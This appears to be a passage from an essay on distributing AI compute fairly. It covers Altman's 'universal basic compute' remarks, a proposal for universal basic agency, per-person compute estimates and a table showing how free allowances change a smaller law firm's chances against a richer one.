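Altman first proposed giving compute to individuals in May 2024 on the All-In podcast, where he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot notes that he never went into further detail.

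Sam Altman returned to the idea in *Three Observations*, where he called a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth one of several strange-sounding ideas that OpenAI was open to. He also thought that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing. By March 2026 he seemed to prefer making AI abundant and cheap. Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* reports his warning that scarce AI either "kind of goes to rich people" or leaves society to ration it by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly.

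A compute allowance that people can resell is close to a cash payment. Someone short of money would sell her share and be better off, but the buyers would mostly be the same firms that win compute auctions. An allowance that people can't sell would leave more people with compute, though much of it might go unused.

Altman has since given a reason for keeping compute in data centres instead of people's homes. In *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*, Holwerda (2026) quotes him calling it "quite terrible" for everybody to have scarce memory in their own computer and use it 5% of the time. If that figure is right, a data centre that kept the same memory constantly busy could do up to 20 times as much with it. But people would then depend on an allowance that the data centre's owner could change or end, which isn't a risk with memory in their own laptops.

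Sharp and colleagues discuss a different guarantee, which they call universal basic agency. On this view, justice requires that every citizen have access to capable agents, even if other people can run better agents or more of them. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones. They warn that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and that laws to redistribute compute might take it from large projects that benefit society.

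### What a small allowance changes

The world has little AI compute per person. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the total at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Divided equally, that would give each person three and a half minutes of one H100 a day. If governments reserved a tenth of it for a universal allowance, each person would get 21 seconds a day. An allowance of $10 a month for everyone alive would cost about $980 billion a year, more than the five largest American cloud and internet companies expected to invest in 2026.

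Even a small compute allowance is valuable in absolute terms, because many everyday questions need little compute. People who otherwise have no access gain the most from it.

For contests, the table returns to the law firms that spend $300 and $30,000 a month, and gives both the same free allowance.

| Monthly allowance for each firm | Budget gap afterwards | Smaller firm's share, r = 1 | Smaller firm's share, r = 0.3 |
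|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 1 | 1% | 20% |
| $300 | 51 to 1 | 2% | 24% |
| $1,000 | 24 to 1 | 4% | 28% |
| $10,000 | 3.9 to 1 | 20% | 40% |

A $1,000 allowance more than quadruples the smaller firm's resources but still leaves it far from equal to the larger firm. If r is 1, the smaller firm goes from winning 1 case in 100 to winning 4. Only an allowance close to the larger firm's own spending would make the two comparable, and nobody has proposed one that large. If r is well below 1, the smaller firm's chances were already better, and the allowance improves them only a little.

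An allowance of compute matters more to someone who had none. With no compute, the formula gives a share of zero for any r above zero. With a thousandth of the opponent's compute, the share is 11% if r is 0.3, but only 0.1% if r is 1.

People with a common cause could pool their allowances. If a tenth of the world's compute went to the universal allowance, a million tenants or union members would together have the equivalent of 244 H100s running around the clock. That is tiny compared with a large AI company's compute, but it might be more than a landlord or employer would use in a dispute with them. Pooling requires transferable allowances, which the rich could again buy up unless the rules forbid sales.

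Giving both sides of a contest equal limits might be cheaper than equalising compute across society. A court could limit each side to the same number of pages, or even the same compute budget during a hearing. *The Agentic Web* mentions a related proposal, in which agents carry credentials so that people can have their own agents deal only with agents of similar capability, but says a solution is unlikely to be easy. A court could check which agents took part in a hearing, but it would struggle to find out how much compute each side had used to prepare.
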